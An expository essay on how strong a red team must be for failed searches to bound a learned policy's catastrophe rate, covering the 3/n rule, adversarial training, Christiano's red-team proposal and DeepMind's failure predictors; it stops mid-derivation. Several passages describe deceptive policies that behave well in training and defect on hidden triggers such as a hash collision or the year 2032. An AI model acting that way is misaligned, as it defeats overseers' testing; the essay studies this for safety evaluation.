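# How strong must a red team be for its failure to find catastrophes to tell us how safe a learned policy is?

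## Background: failure rates, worst cases and what a failed search shows

A red team is a group of people, or a program, that searches for situations in which a system fails. Developers use red teams to test machine-learning systems because a system can do well on nearly every input and still fail badly on a few, often in ways that nobody expected. A failure found by the red team shows developers that the system can fail, but how much they learn from a search that finds nothing depends on how good the red team was.

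In a self-driving car, for example, the policy is a learned rule that maps what the car observes (camera images, its own speed) to what it does (steer, brake, accelerate). A catastrophic failure is an output or action so bad that even one occurrence is unacceptable, such as a crash that seriously injures or kills someone. The deployment distribution is the set of situations that arise in real use, each with its probability. For the car, these are mostly dry roads and ordinary traffic, occasionally a child stepping out from behind a van, and very rarely a mattress in the fast lane. The failure rate is the probability of a catastrophic failure per episode, mile, hour or query. The unit matters because a rate per trip is much larger than a rate per mile.

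*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) defines the failure rate formally. Each episode starts from an initial condition $X$, such as the shape of the road, which the environment draws from a distribution $P_X$. The outcome also depends on chance events $Z$, which the tester neither sees nor controls. A function $c(X,Z)$ equals 1 if the episode contains a catastrophic failure and 0 if it does not. The failure rate per episode is the average of $c$ over real use, $p = \mathbb{E}[c(X,Z)]$.

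The catastrophe oracle is the person or system that decides whether $c$ is 1. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) assume an oracle that recognises catastrophes reliably during training but is too expensive to run on everything in deployment. Human labellers, for example, might examine tens of thousands of outputs closely, but not hundreds of millions. A serious crash is easy to recognise, but harm in text can be much harder to spot, and a red team cannot report a failure that its oracle misses.

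An adversary is any person or program that searches for failures, and adversarial training retrains the policy on the failures it finds. For the car, an adversary might vary simulated junctions until the car hits something. The developers add the junctions where it crashed to the training data, retrain the policy and let the adversary search again. If all goes well, the adversary eventually stops finding failures.

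### Three claims that go by the name of guarantee

At that point someone may want to say that the policy comes with a guarantee. The word can stand for any of these claims:

- No input at all makes the policy fail.
- No input that real use can produce makes the policy fail.
- In real use, the policy fails with probability at most $\epsilon$ per mile, where $\epsilon$ is some small number that the developers fix in advance.

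The claim about all inputs covers every pattern of pixels that could reach the cameras, including static that would never occur on a real street. The claim about real inputs excludes such static but still covers a mattress in the fast lane. The claim about the rate allows the policy to fail on the mattress, provided mattresses are rare enough. Each claim in the list implies the weaker ones below it.

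The three claims also take different evidence to refute. If a burst of static makes the car swerve, that refutes the claim about all inputs but not the other two. A crash into the mattress refutes both the claim about all inputs and the claim about real inputs. To refute the claim about the rate, a critic has to show that the failures together have a probability above $\epsilon$, which a single striking example can't do. So a red team can find a spectacular failure without settling whether the policy is fit for use.

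The phrase "real use can produce" is ambiguous, though. If a prankster can put tape on a road sign, taped signs belong to the deployment distribution, and their probability depends on how often pranksters do this. Ziegler and colleagues name two ways a failure can escape ordinary training. Conditions in deployment may differ from those in the training data, because the world has changed or because someone hostile is part of it. Or the conditions may be the same, but the failure is too rare to have appeared in training.

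The first two claims are worst-case guarantees, which are justified claims about every situation in a stated set. Testing can refute such a claim but can't establish it unless the testers can try every member of the set. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) therefore separates adversarial testing from formal verification, which yields a certificate, a mathematical proof that no input in a stated set violates a stated property. Such a proof needs a set that can be defined mathematically, such as "this image with each pixel changed by at most a small amount". Nobody has a formula for "any street". Of these claims, ordinary testing can support only the one about the rate, and the amount of testing it needs is easy to work out.

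### What plain testing can show

Suppose the car fails with probability $p$ on each mile, independently of every other mile. The probability that it drives $n$ miles without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Now suppose it has done exactly that. Which values of $p$ are still believable? The usual convention rejects any value that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

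$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 .$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ failure-free trials is $p \approx 3/n$. Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read or write reports of operations with no complications, and gave it for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 300 clean operations can claim only that the complication rate is below 1%.

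Read in the other direction, the rule gives the price of a safety claim. Showing that a rate lies below $\epsilon$ takes about $3/\epsilon$ clean trials at 95% confidence, and on the order of $1/\epsilon$ at any reasonable confidence. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company for which one at-fault crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Its break-even failure rate is $10^{-8}$ per mile, so it must test-drive at least 100 million miles before it has reasonable grounds to think the car worth deploying. Even that is on the lenient side: a car exactly at the break-even rate gets through 100 million miles without a crash about 37% of the time ($e^{-1}$). Doubling the distance cuts this to about 13.5%. (The paper's appendix puts the second figure above 50%, which looks like a slip, since its own limit formula gives $e^{-2}$.)

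In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock ran this calculation with real traffic figures. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, and the test would take longer if any deaths occurred. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same hundred cars 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years.

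Rates this small still matter because they compound. If each mile carries a failure probability of $\epsilon$, the probability of at least one failure in $N$ miles is

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^N \approx 1-e^{-\epsilon N}.$$

Suppose a car has a catastrophic failure rate of $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ per mile and covers 50,000 miles a year. Its chance of a catastrophic failure in that year is about 0.05%, which its owner might well accept. A fleet of 10,000 such cars drives 500 million miles a year, and its chance of at least one catastrophic failure is $1-e^{-5}$, or 99.3%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the operator needs a rate of about $2\times10^{-11}$ per mile. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that the cars have reached that rate would take 150 billion miles without a catastrophic failure, or 300 years of driving by the whole fleet. For a fleet of any size, ruling out a 1% chance of failure over some period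 of use takes about 300 times as much testing as use.

How low a failure rate society should demand is a separate question, which aviation and machinery standards address with numerical targets. Calculating whether tests support a given rate assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the deployment distribution, and that the policy stays the same throughout. Tests seldom meet these assumptions in full. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on the System Safety mailing list, describes this as assuming the "invariance of everything", but defends the calculation as a check on overoptimism, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too strong.

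Waymo, which runs a driverless ride-hailing service, had by June 2026 driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel, very close to the RAND figure. In the company's own data, crashes with serious injury or worse occurred at a rate of about 0.01 per million miles, roughly three in all, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The zero-failure formula therefore does not apply if serious injury counts as failure. The data are strong evidence of an improvement over human drivers, which is easier to show than a rate near zero. They come from five metropolitan areas with no appreciable snowfall, so they do not establish a rate for Buffalo in January.

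### What makes an adversary strong

Most test miles cover situations that the policy handles easily. An adversary tries to construct situations where failure is likely. Suppose the policy fails with probability one in 10,000 on each simulated mile the adversary constructs, and one in 100 million on each ordinary mile. By the same arithmetic, the adversary needs about 30,000 miles for a 95% chance of at least one failure, and random testing needs about 300 million.

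Adversary strength is how likely an adversary is to find the failures that exist, and it depends partly on access. An outsider may see only what the car does. An insider may also see the scores that the policy assigns to possible actions, its weights (the numbers set by training) or its internal states while it drives. With the weights, the adversary can compute gradients, which show in what direction to change an input to make the policy do worse, instead of guessing. More queries also make an adversary stronger, since each one is another chance to hit a failure. So does more computing power, which lets the adversary screen many candidate situations before choosing one for a costly test.

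Skill is harder to measure. Ziegler and colleagues hired contractors to write text that would get past a filter, and contractors succeeded faster with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested substitutes. A description such as "human red team" is therefore a poor guide to strength unless it includes the tools used and the hours spent.

The results also depend on which inputs the adversary may use. Much research on image classifiers allows only tiny changes to an existing picture. Ziegler and colleagues let their attackers write whatever they liked. Uesato and colleagues allowed only situations that the deployment distribution could produce, so every failure they found could really occur. A wide set makes failures easier to find, but some of them may never come up in use. With a narrow set, even a perfect search can miss a situation that kills someone. A simulator narrows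 the set without anyone deciding to. If its programmers never thought of mattresses, an adversary working inside it can't find a failure that involves one.

Unlike random testing, testing with a powerful adversary does not directly bound the failure rate in real use. If the adversary builds 30,000 hard miles and the car survives them all, the $3/n$ rule bounds the failure rate only on the kind of miles the adversary builds. Bounding the rate in real use requires a link between the two, such as a limit on how much more likely any given failure can be in real use than in the red team's tests.

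### The objective of adversarial training

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form. In notation that suits a driving policy, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta,x')\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, and $x$ is a training situation, such as a recorded junction, drawn from the training distribution $D$. The adversary may replace $x$ with any variation $x'$ from the set $S(x)$, such as the same junction with different weather, different speeds or a cyclist in another place. The loss $L(\theta,x')$ measures how badly a policy with weights $\theta$ does in situation $x'$. In the inner maximisation, the adversary finds the worst permitted variation. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average of the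 resulting losses over training situations, and in the outer minimisation the developers choose weights that make this average as small as possible.

A low value of the formula shows robustness only relative to $S$, which the developers have to specify before they start. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, notes that adding adversarial examples to the training data offers no robustness guarantee against novel kinds of attack. The average can also be low while one junction in a million remains deadly. And nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers use an actual adversary instead. The worst loss it finds is only a lower bound on the true worst loss, so a weak adversary makes the objective look lower than it is. Ziegler and colleagues attach the corresponding condition to their own method, saying that adversarial training pushes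 a model away from catastrophic failures if the attacks "sufficiently cover the space of catastrophic inputs".

### When the search finds nothing

A failure that the adversary has found, and that the oracle has judged correctly, proves that the policy has a flaw. It doesn't matter whether the adversary was clever or lucky. An unsuccessful search has no such independence from the searcher. Let $h$ be the probability, before the search, that the policy has a flaw of the kind in question, and let $s$ be the probability that this adversary would find the flaw if it were there. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a flaw after an unsuccessful search is

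$$\frac{h(1-s)}{1-hs}.$$

Suppose the a priori probability of a flaw is $h = 0.5$. If the adversary would find an existing flaw nine times out of ten, a failed search lowers that probability to about 9%. If it would find the flaw only one time in ten, the probability falls only to 47%. If it could not find the flaw at all, the probability stays at 50%, however long it searches.

Kohli and colleagues report that many image classifiers looked robust against weak adversaries and then showed essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. The early attacks had failed because they were poor. Reviewers of medical trials face the same problem when a report mentions no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the methods of detection were, as well as how many patients were studied and for how long. The $3/n$ rule accounts for the number of patients, but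 thoroughness remains a matter of judgement.

For learned policies, $s$ is essential but can rarely be measured. It also falls during adversarial training, because each round removes failures that the adversary is good at finding, so the remaining failures are increasingly ones it is bad at finding. Uesato and colleagues describe an extreme example, an adversary that only reruns the situations in which the policy failed during training. A policy can learn to handle all of those situations and still have other failures, which this adversary will never detect. An adversary's $s$ against the first version of a policy therefore cannot be carried over to the last version, and an adversary that had no part in the training gives a more informative test.

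## The 2016 proposal: a red team "better than nature"

In two essays of May 2016, one on learning with catastrophes and one on red teams, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how developers could train a policy that never fails catastrophically, not even once. Since catastrophes are often too rare to appear in ordinary training data, he proposed that a red team should produce them during training, where they do no harm. If the red team is better than nature at making the policy fail, and still can't do it, then nature shouldn't manage it either. ("Nature" here means whatever the policy meets in real use.)

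### Learning with catastrophes

In Christiano's model, a policy goes through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of everything the policy observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developers can show the catastrophe oracle any transcript, including invented ones, so they can start training against catastrophes before the policy has any contact with the real world. In real use, the policy can't consult the oracle, because nobody has time to review each action before the policy takes it.

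Christiano judges a learning method by its probability of catastrophe and by the reward it collects if no catastrophe occurs. The policy only has to do as well as the best policy of its kind that never makes a catastrophic decision, which is a slightly lower target than the usual one of matching the best policy of its kind. For example, a driverless car doesn't have to match the journey times of a reckless driver who happens not to have crashed.

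The model assumes that at least one policy avoids catastrophe whatever nature does. If the oracle looked only at outcomes, this would be false, since nature could drop a bridge on the car no matter how it drove. Christiano's oracle marks a transcript as catastrophic only if the policy made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the policy to cope with them. The falling bridge doesn't count because the policy made no bad decision. The plausibility condition stops the red team from winning with nonsensical inputs, but if the oracle wrongly dismisses a mattress in the fast lane as implausible, the policy never learns to handle one.

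For a weak system, the oracle can be a person. A powerful system might take a disastrous action that looks harmless to a person, so Christiano wants the oracle to be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the policy it judges. He treats building such an oracle as a separate problem.

Other models let the policy ask a mentor for help while it is in use. Plaut et al. (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that even then a learner must in general keep querying its mentor at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The rate can fall towards zero only if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that standard online methods can learn. Christiano's policy can't ask for help once an episode has begun, so all its protection has to come from the search beforehand.

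### The hardening loop

With unlimited access to the oracle, developers could "harden" any learning algorithm by doing the following before each real episode:

1. Run the current policy in every possible environment and show the oracle each transcript.
2. If the oracle finds a catastrophe, add that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain, and go back to step 1.

If a full pass finds no catastrophe, the real episode can't end in one, provided the policy behaves the same way when the same situation recurs.

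Christiano states that the loop ends if the learning algorithm is competent. The loop needs at most as many repairs as it takes to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of real episodes. We can reconstruct the reasoning by comparing the learner with a policy that never fails. In each catastrophe the learner scores −1, where the safe policy would have scored at least 0, so the learner falls at least one point further behind. In a real episode it can catch up by at most one point. After $M$ catastrophes and $K$ real episodes it is therefore at least $M-K$ points behind. If competence means never falling more than $R$ points behind, then $M \le R + K$, which limits the number of repairs.

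The trouble is step 1. If each of 100 moments in an episode can go two ways, there are $2^{100}$ environments, or about $10^{30}$. A computer that tried a billion of them per second would need 40 trillion years.

Christiano therefore replaces the exhaustive search with a game. A second learned program, the adversary, plays the part of the environment and wins if the transcript is catastrophic. When it wins, the transcript goes into the policy's training data with a reward of −1 and into the adversary's with +1. When it loses, the adversary gets −1. The real episode goes ahead only after the adversary has lost $N$ games in a row.

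$N$ lost games don't provide the proof that a complete search would have. Christiano wrote that the approach had serious problems and he didn't think it could work on its own, but he hoped to combine it with other techniques.

### The ratio bound

Christiano's standard concerns what the red team and nature can each produce at all. To determine how much better than nature the red team must be to bound a failure rate, it helps to compare probabilities instead. The derivation that follows is an addition to Christiano's argument.

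Freeze the policy, so that it no longer learns. Let $F$ be the set of transcripts in which it fails catastrophically. Let $P_{\text{real}}(\tau)$ be the probability that an episode of real use produces the transcript $\tau$, and $P_{\text{red}}(\tau)$ the probability that a game against the red team does. Suppose that for some number $a$, the ratio bound,

$$P_{\text{real}}(\tau) \le a\,P_{\text{red}}(\tau)\quad\text{for every }\tau\in F .$$

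In words, no failure is more than $a$ times as likely in real use as it is under the red team. Adding up both sides over all the failures gives

$$p \le a\,r ,$$

where $p$ is the failure rate per episode in real use and $r$ is the failure rate per game. If the policy survives $N$ games without a failure, the $3/n$ rule gives $r \le 3/N$ at 95% confidence, and so

$$p \le \frac{3a}{N}.$$

The adversary may go on learning during these games, as long as the ratio bound holds for every version of it.

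A target failure rate of $10^{-8}$ per episode requires $3a/10^{-8}$ clean games. The last column of the table assumes that a human oracle spends one minute on each transcript.

| Ratio bound $a$ | Clean games needed | Time to judge them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 0.001 | 300,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 | 300 million | 5 million hours |
| 1,000 | 300 billion | 5 billion hours |

With $a = 1$, the red team is no more efficient than random testing. With $a = 0.001$, it makes every failure at least a thousand times as likely as in real use, and one person could judge the games in about two and a half working years. In Christiano's online version, where the policy keeps learning, the developers would have to repeat the whole process before every real episode.

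A red team for the driverless car could reach $a = 0.001$ by a simple method. Suppose that hazardous situations make up one thousandth of all real driving, and the red team draws only from these, in their natural proportions. Every hazardous situation is then a thousand times likelier in a game than on the road. But if the car also has a failure that occurs on an empty road in good weather, the red team never produces it. No finite $a$ satisfies the condition for that failure, and the bound disappears. To get it back, the red team could play half its games on ordinary roads, but for failures there $a$ would be about 2, which is worse than random testing. (Importance sampling handles this better when the testers know how likely each situation is, because it can use the actual ratios and not just the largest one.)

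More generally, let $u$ be the probability per episode of a failure that the red team can't produce. The bound becomes

$$p \le \frac{3a}{N} + u ,$$

and no number of games makes $u$ any smaller. If $u$ is $10^{-7}$, the policy misses its target of $10^{-8}$ even if the red team plays forever.

Long episodes make a small ratio harder to achieve. The policy is the same in both settings, so the probabilities of its actions cancel out of $P_{\text{real}}(\tau)/P_{\text{red}}(\tau)$, leaving a product of ratios, one for each move by the environment. Suppose that at each of 100 steps, nature is 10% more likely than the red team to make the move that leads to the failure. The ratio for the whole episode is then $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000.

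The clean games must also come after the last repair, and the developers must decide on the test in advance. The run of $N$ games that ends Christiano's loop doesn't quite qualify. Suppose retraining achieves nothing, and 100 successive versions of the policy each fail at a rate of $3/N$ per game. Each version has about a 5% chance of surviving $N$ games, so the chance that at least one survives is 99%. To claim the bound, the developers should freeze the version that survived and play another $N$ games against it.

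### A red team as a probability distribution

*Online Learning 2*, a post describing an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, treats the red team as a probability distribution over inputs. The learner faces a bandit problem, in which it can try out $K$ candidate policies and watch them fail during an exploration phase. Afterwards it must commit to one that does well and almost never causes a catastrophe.

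For each candidate, the post defines a risk distribution $q$, which gives the probability of each situation in real use, given that the candidate fails catastrophically. The learner doesn't know $q$ but has a guess $\hat q$, and this guess plays the part of the red team. The post assumes that the guess contains a "grain of truth", meaning that for some known constant $g$

$$\hat q(x) \ge \frac{q(x)}{g}\quad\text{for every situation }x .$$

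The post writes $a$ for the constant $g$, which is different from the ratio bound $a$ used here. For a situation in which the policy fails, $q(x) = P_{\text{real}}(x)/p$. Substituting this into the assumption gives $P_{\text{real}}(x) \le g\,p\,\hat q(x)$, so the ratio bound is $a = gp$. The inequality $p \le ar$ then becomes $p \le gpr$. If the policy has any failures, $p > 0$, so $r \ge 1/g$.

With $g = 1{,}000$, any policy that can fail in real use, however rarely, fails in at least one in 1,000 of the red team's games. About 3,000 games without a failure would then show at 95% confidence that the policy has no failures. The same number of games would be enough whether the target was $10^{-8}$ or $10^{-12}$.

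The assumption has to be just as strong. If the only remaining flaw is a single situation that real use produces once in a trillion episodes, the red team must produce exactly that situation once in 1,000 tries. It must do so for every candidate policy, including those that adversarial training has cleared of their obvious flaws. The post acknowledges that such a situation may be very hard to guess. It also assumes that the learner knows the deployment distribution and that one candidate carries no risk.

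The post proves how much the guess would save. Let $b$ be the largest possible reward, $\epsilon$ the shortfall in performance that the learner will accept, $\delta$ the permitted chance of missing that standard, and $\lambda$ the risk tolerance, so that a catastrophe costs $1/\lambda$. Without the guess, a standard method needs a number of exploration steps proportional to

$$K\left(b+\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)^2\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

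With the guess, the learner can sample dangerous situations directly and cap the penalty for each one, and the term $1/\lambda$ gives way to $g(\epsilon+b)$:

$$K\bigl(b+g(\epsilon+b)\bigr)^2\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

For $b=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$, $\lambda=10^{-8}$ and $g=1{,}000$, this is about eight billion times smaller.

Christiano commented that repeatedly testing a candidate on samples from the guess could give a similar conclusion. He also asked why the work required grew with the square of the constant, when he expected it to grow in proportion. (The number of clean games above, $3g$, does grow in proportion.) Taylor replied that the square was almost certainly unnecessary, and that the point was to replace a dependence on $1/\lambda$, which is huge, with one on the quality of the guess.

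A follow-up, *Online learning 3: adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, takes situations from an opponent instead of a fixed distribution, so the learner must decide for itself when to explore. It still needs a grain of truth, now in the form of estimates of how often it should check for catastrophes. The estimates must not be too low, and their sum can be too high by at most a constant factor. Someone must therefore still know in advance roughly where the danger lies.

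### Failures that a red team cannot produce

Sometimes a policy can recognise a situation that no red team can construct. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns a text of any length into a short string of digits. Computing the string is easy, but with a good hash function nobody can find a collision, which is a pair of different texts that give the same string. Collisions exist because there are more texts than strings. A policy could behave perfectly until it observes a collision and then do something terrible. The policy could check for a collision in a moment, but the red team would have to break the hash function to produce one. Even a red team that has read the policy's code and knows what triggers the failure can't demonstrate it.

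Such a trigger can still turn up in real use. In February 2017, nine months after Christiano's essays, researchers published the first collision for SHA-1, a hash function that was still widely used. A policy with a SHA-1 trigger could have passed almost any red-team test in 2016 and failed the following year. In the bound, $u$ would have been close to zero during the tests and jumped when the collision appeared.

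*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* takes a similar example from Christiano, in which the policy waits for the factors of RSA-2048, a number that nobody has factored. The post generalises this to any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a policy with a cryptographic trigger by accident. The worry is a deceptive policy, which behaves well during training because it aims to do something else later, and so looks for reliable signs that training is over. The date is a much simpler sign, as in the example from Hilton (2025), *Low probability estimation*, of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A red team can easily type "2032" into a document, but it would struggle to fake a year's news well enough to convince a suspicious policy.

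Nor does a policy need a trigger at all. Suppose it fails with the same small probability in every episode, whatever happens. The red team then has nothing to work with, because no situation is more dangerous than any other, and $a$ can't fall below 1. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* analyses this case on the assumption that tests and real use follow the same distribution. If every failure probability from 0 to 1 seems equally likely beforehand, then after $n$ clean episodes the chance of at least one failure in the next $m$ is

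$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

After 300,000 clean games, the next 300,000 real episodes would carry an even chance of catastrophe. The starting assumption is pessimistic, because it treats a failure rate of 90% as just as likely as one of 0.01%, and few people would believe that. As with the $3/n$ rule, testing would have to last much longer than real use to make catastrophe unlikely, and it rarely does. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes the same point about deception, that a system could misbehave rarely enough to get through training but often enough to cause a catastrophe eventually.

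In a February 2018 essay, Christiano gave a more general reason for doubt that doesn't depend on cryptography or deception. Suppose a red team needs $2^k$ seconds to find the $k$th failure. The 25th takes just over a year and the 30th takes 34 years. With a thousand times as much computing power, the red team would find only about ten more failures. Since nature is far more complex than any training procedure, Christiano thought it inevitable that nature would produce many kinds of failure that the red team had missed.

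The undiscovered failures in this example are rare. If the developers fixed the first 25, the red team would run into one of the others about once per year of searching. But if a million copies of the policy were in use, and each ran into failures as often as the red team does, one of them would fail about every 34 seconds.

### Meeting the standard and knowing it

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied to Christiano's 2018 essay that a red team with enough extra information about the policy might well meet the standard. But he thought it would be very hard to meet it *knowably*, with a strong argument that the red team would find every potential problem.

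The ratio bound shows why. The red team might really have $a = 0.001$, in which case 300,000 clean games would be enough. But the developers can only calculate the ratio for failures they know about. The failures that the red team has found are mostly the ones it produces easily, so their ratios look better than those of the failures it missed. If an accident in real use reveals a failure that the red team would hardly ever have produced, the developers learn that $a$ is at least as large as that failure's ratio. Evidence of this kind can raise an estimate of $a$ but can't put an upper limit on it.

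A ceiling has to come from an argument about how the red team works. For the car, that argument could use traffic statistics and a list of hazards, and it would hold only if the list was complete and the roads stayed much the same. Nobody has a comparable list for a policy that reads and writes arbitrary text.

### Strengthening the red team

The oracle can verify a red team's successes no matter who achieves them, so developers can pay outsiders for each failure they find, or train an adversary by reward, as in Christiano's game. This works best while failures are common. Once the adversary loses every game, its reward is always −1, so it can no longer learn from the reward which attacks came close.

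Christiano also wants the overseers to be considerably smarter than the policy. He hopes to achieve this through amplification, in which many AI systems help a person, and he would strengthen the red team the same way. A smarter red team should find more of the failures that take ingenuity to construct. Being smarter doesn't help with a hash collision, since good hash functions are designed to withstand any opponent with a realistic amount of computing power.

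Developers can also make the red team's task easier by changing the policy's input. Suppose the car's policy receives a list of nearby objects and their speeds instead of camera images. The red team then has to fake only the list. This can reduce the ratio bound, because many situations that used to differ now look the same to the policy. It no longer matters if the red team never produced a van in one particular shade of grey, because every van appears in the list as "van". Similarly, a filter that distorted long strings of digits would probably destroy a hash collision before the policy could recognise it. However, these changes also remove information the policy may need. If the list has no entry for mattresses, the policy can't avoid one. The component that writes the list can also fail.

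A bolder change is to ask the red team for a description instead of an actual input. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls such a description a pseudo-input, and "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" would be one. The overseers then estimate how likely real use is to produce an input that fits the description, and how likely the policy is to behave unacceptably if it does. The product of the two is a probability of failure, and nobody has had to factor anything. But the overseers must now predict what the policy would do with an input that they can't show it. They also have to reject descriptions such as "an input that makes the policy kill everyone", which fit no particular situation and which no policy could be trained to handle. (Some adversaries avoid describing inputs altogether and act directly on the policy's internal states.)

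The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano later founded, hopes to calculate the red team's success rate without waiting for a success. It treats the red team as a process that generates inputs and tries to estimate the probability of a catastrophe under that process. Suppose the oracle objects to an action only if 20 warning signs are all present, and each is present in 1% of cases. If the signs are independent, the probability of an objection is $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, which is far too small to measure by sampling. Such a calculation would replace the $3/N$ in the ratio bound $3a/N$ with a much smaller number, so developers could tolerate a much larger $a$. So far this is mostly a hope. When the organisation published the proposal, its methods had not outperformed importance sampling in experiments, and it acknowledged that they could still miss an input that the policy can be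 expected to meet but the red team can't produce.

### Malign and benign failures

Christiano's 2018 essay also narrows the set of failures that the red team has to rule out. In a benign failure, the policy meets something new and handles it badly, as when a self-driving car fails to recognise a mattress and crashes. Such a failure is benign even if people die. In a malign failure, the policy still acts competently but pursues a goal that nobody intended, as when an AI assistant quietly moves its owner's money into an account of its own. Christiano thinks it is neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, but he hopes that developers can eliminate malign ones.

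Christiano is hopeful because a malign failure requires intelligence, and a policy gets its intelligence only from training. A part of the policy that does nothing on the training data has had no chance to become intelligent. So any part that could carry out a malign plan must already be active during training, and developers might be able to notice it then, even if they can't produce the situation in which it would cause harm. Shah at first took this to mean that policies never behave intelligently outside their training data, and he wasn't confident of that. Christiano clarified that he meant only that the intelligent parts must do something during training, and Shah accepted this.

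If the argument is right, the developers can look for the collision-triggered policy without having to find a collision, provided they can understand what goes on inside the policy. Christiano warned against relying too heavily on that understanding. Developers who repeatedly find dangerous mechanisms inside the policy and train them away may remove only the ones they can understand. He advised developers with any doubts about their methods to treat even one such discovery as a near miss, and to seriously rework the project before continuing.

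## Simulated driving: estimating rare failures with a learned adversary

Testers who work in a simulator can know how likely each situation is, because they wrote the program that generates the situations. Christiano's red team lacked this knowledge. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used it to estimate a policy's failure rate from the failures an adversary found. The adversary learned which situations were likely to make the policy fail and tested it in those. The team then corrected the estimate to account for how the adversary had chosen the situations.

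### A racing car and a humanoid

One of the two policies drove a car in the racing game TORCS. It earned reward for speed, and any collision with a wall counted as a catastrophic failure. Each episode used a new track, and 12 numbers described its shape. The other policy had to keep a simulated human body standing, and failed if the head dropped below 70 centimetres. The body started each episode in one of about 60 million poses recorded from another trained policy. The team left out recordings that ended in a fall, so that no failure would be due to a hopeless starting position.

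Both policies were fairly reliable. The team had trained the car on sharper bends than the tests contained, which made it crash about 20 times less often. A typical version hit a wall once in 1,000 episodes. A typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. If the developers had tested it on 300,000 random episodes, they would still have had a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls. Developers usually test for much less time than they train, so they would probably have concluded that the humanoid never fell.

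### Learning from weaker agents

The adversary uses a failure predictor, a small neural network that estimates the probability $f(x)$ that the policy fails when it starts in situation $x$. Running the predictor takes almost no compute compared with running an episode. To find a crash, the adversary therefore draws 1,000 random tracks, applies the predictor to all of them and has the car drive only the one with the highest predicted risk. If the car doesn't crash, the adversary draws another 1,000. For the humanoid, it screens 10,000 poses at a time.

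Training the predictor is the hard part, because it needs examples of failures. At one fall in 110,000 episodes, collecting 100 examples would take 11 million episodes. Uesato and colleagues instead used failures from earlier versions of the same policy, which failed far more often and whose records already existed from training. The predictor also took as input how far the version it was judging had progressed in training and how much random noise the training method was adding to its actions. The team discarded data from the beginning of training, when the policy failed at nearly everything.

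A simple model shows why a weak version's failures might help to predict a strong version's. Suppose the probability of failure is a product,

$$f(x,\theta)=g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where $g(x)$ is the difficulty of the situation and $h(\theta)$ is the weakness of version $\theta$. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it supplies examples 100 times as fast, and so the predictor learns $g$ from a hundredth as many episodes. It may still get $h$ badly wrong for the final version, but this does little harm. Doubling every prediction leaves the most dangerous track at the top of the list.

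Real policies don't follow this formula exactly. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final policy fails in ways that look nothing like the earlier failures. That matters for adversarial training, because training on the failures an adversary finds leaves mostly the ones it is bad at finding. They suggested retraining policies on the failures their adversary found but kept the policies fixed in their experiments, so we can't tell from the results how well the adversary would do against a retrained policy.

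### What the 198-fold and 3,100-fold savings measure

The paper's best-known results are a 198-fold reduction for the car and a 3,100-fold reduction for the humanoid in the number of episodes needed to find a single failure. With the predictor, the adversary crashed the car after 5 episodes on average, while random testing took about 1,000. It made the humanoid fall after 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. These figures are medians over five versions of each policy. The reduction ranged from 65-fold to 250-fold for the car and from 2,100-fold to 3,800-fold for the humanoid.

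The savings in time are smaller because training the predictor also takes time. Random testing took 2.7 hours to crash the car, while the adversary took 1.1 minutes plus 5 minutes of training, making it 27 times faster. For the humanoid, the adversary was 61 times faster, including training. These factors would be larger for a real car, since driving real miles takes far longer than simulating them, while training the predictor would take about the same time.

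Finding one failure quickly reveals little about how often the policy fails. The fastest way to find one is to run the most dangerous situation repeatedly. An adversary that knew one deadly track could crash the car on every attempt, whether that track came up once in a thousand races or once in a billion.

### From failures to a failure rate

To recover the rate, the testers count each failure according to how much the adversary exaggerated its situation. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the adversary picks situation $x$, with $P_{\text{real}}(x)$ as before for real use. The failure rate is the sum over all situations of how often each occurs times how often the policy fails there. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(x)$ gives

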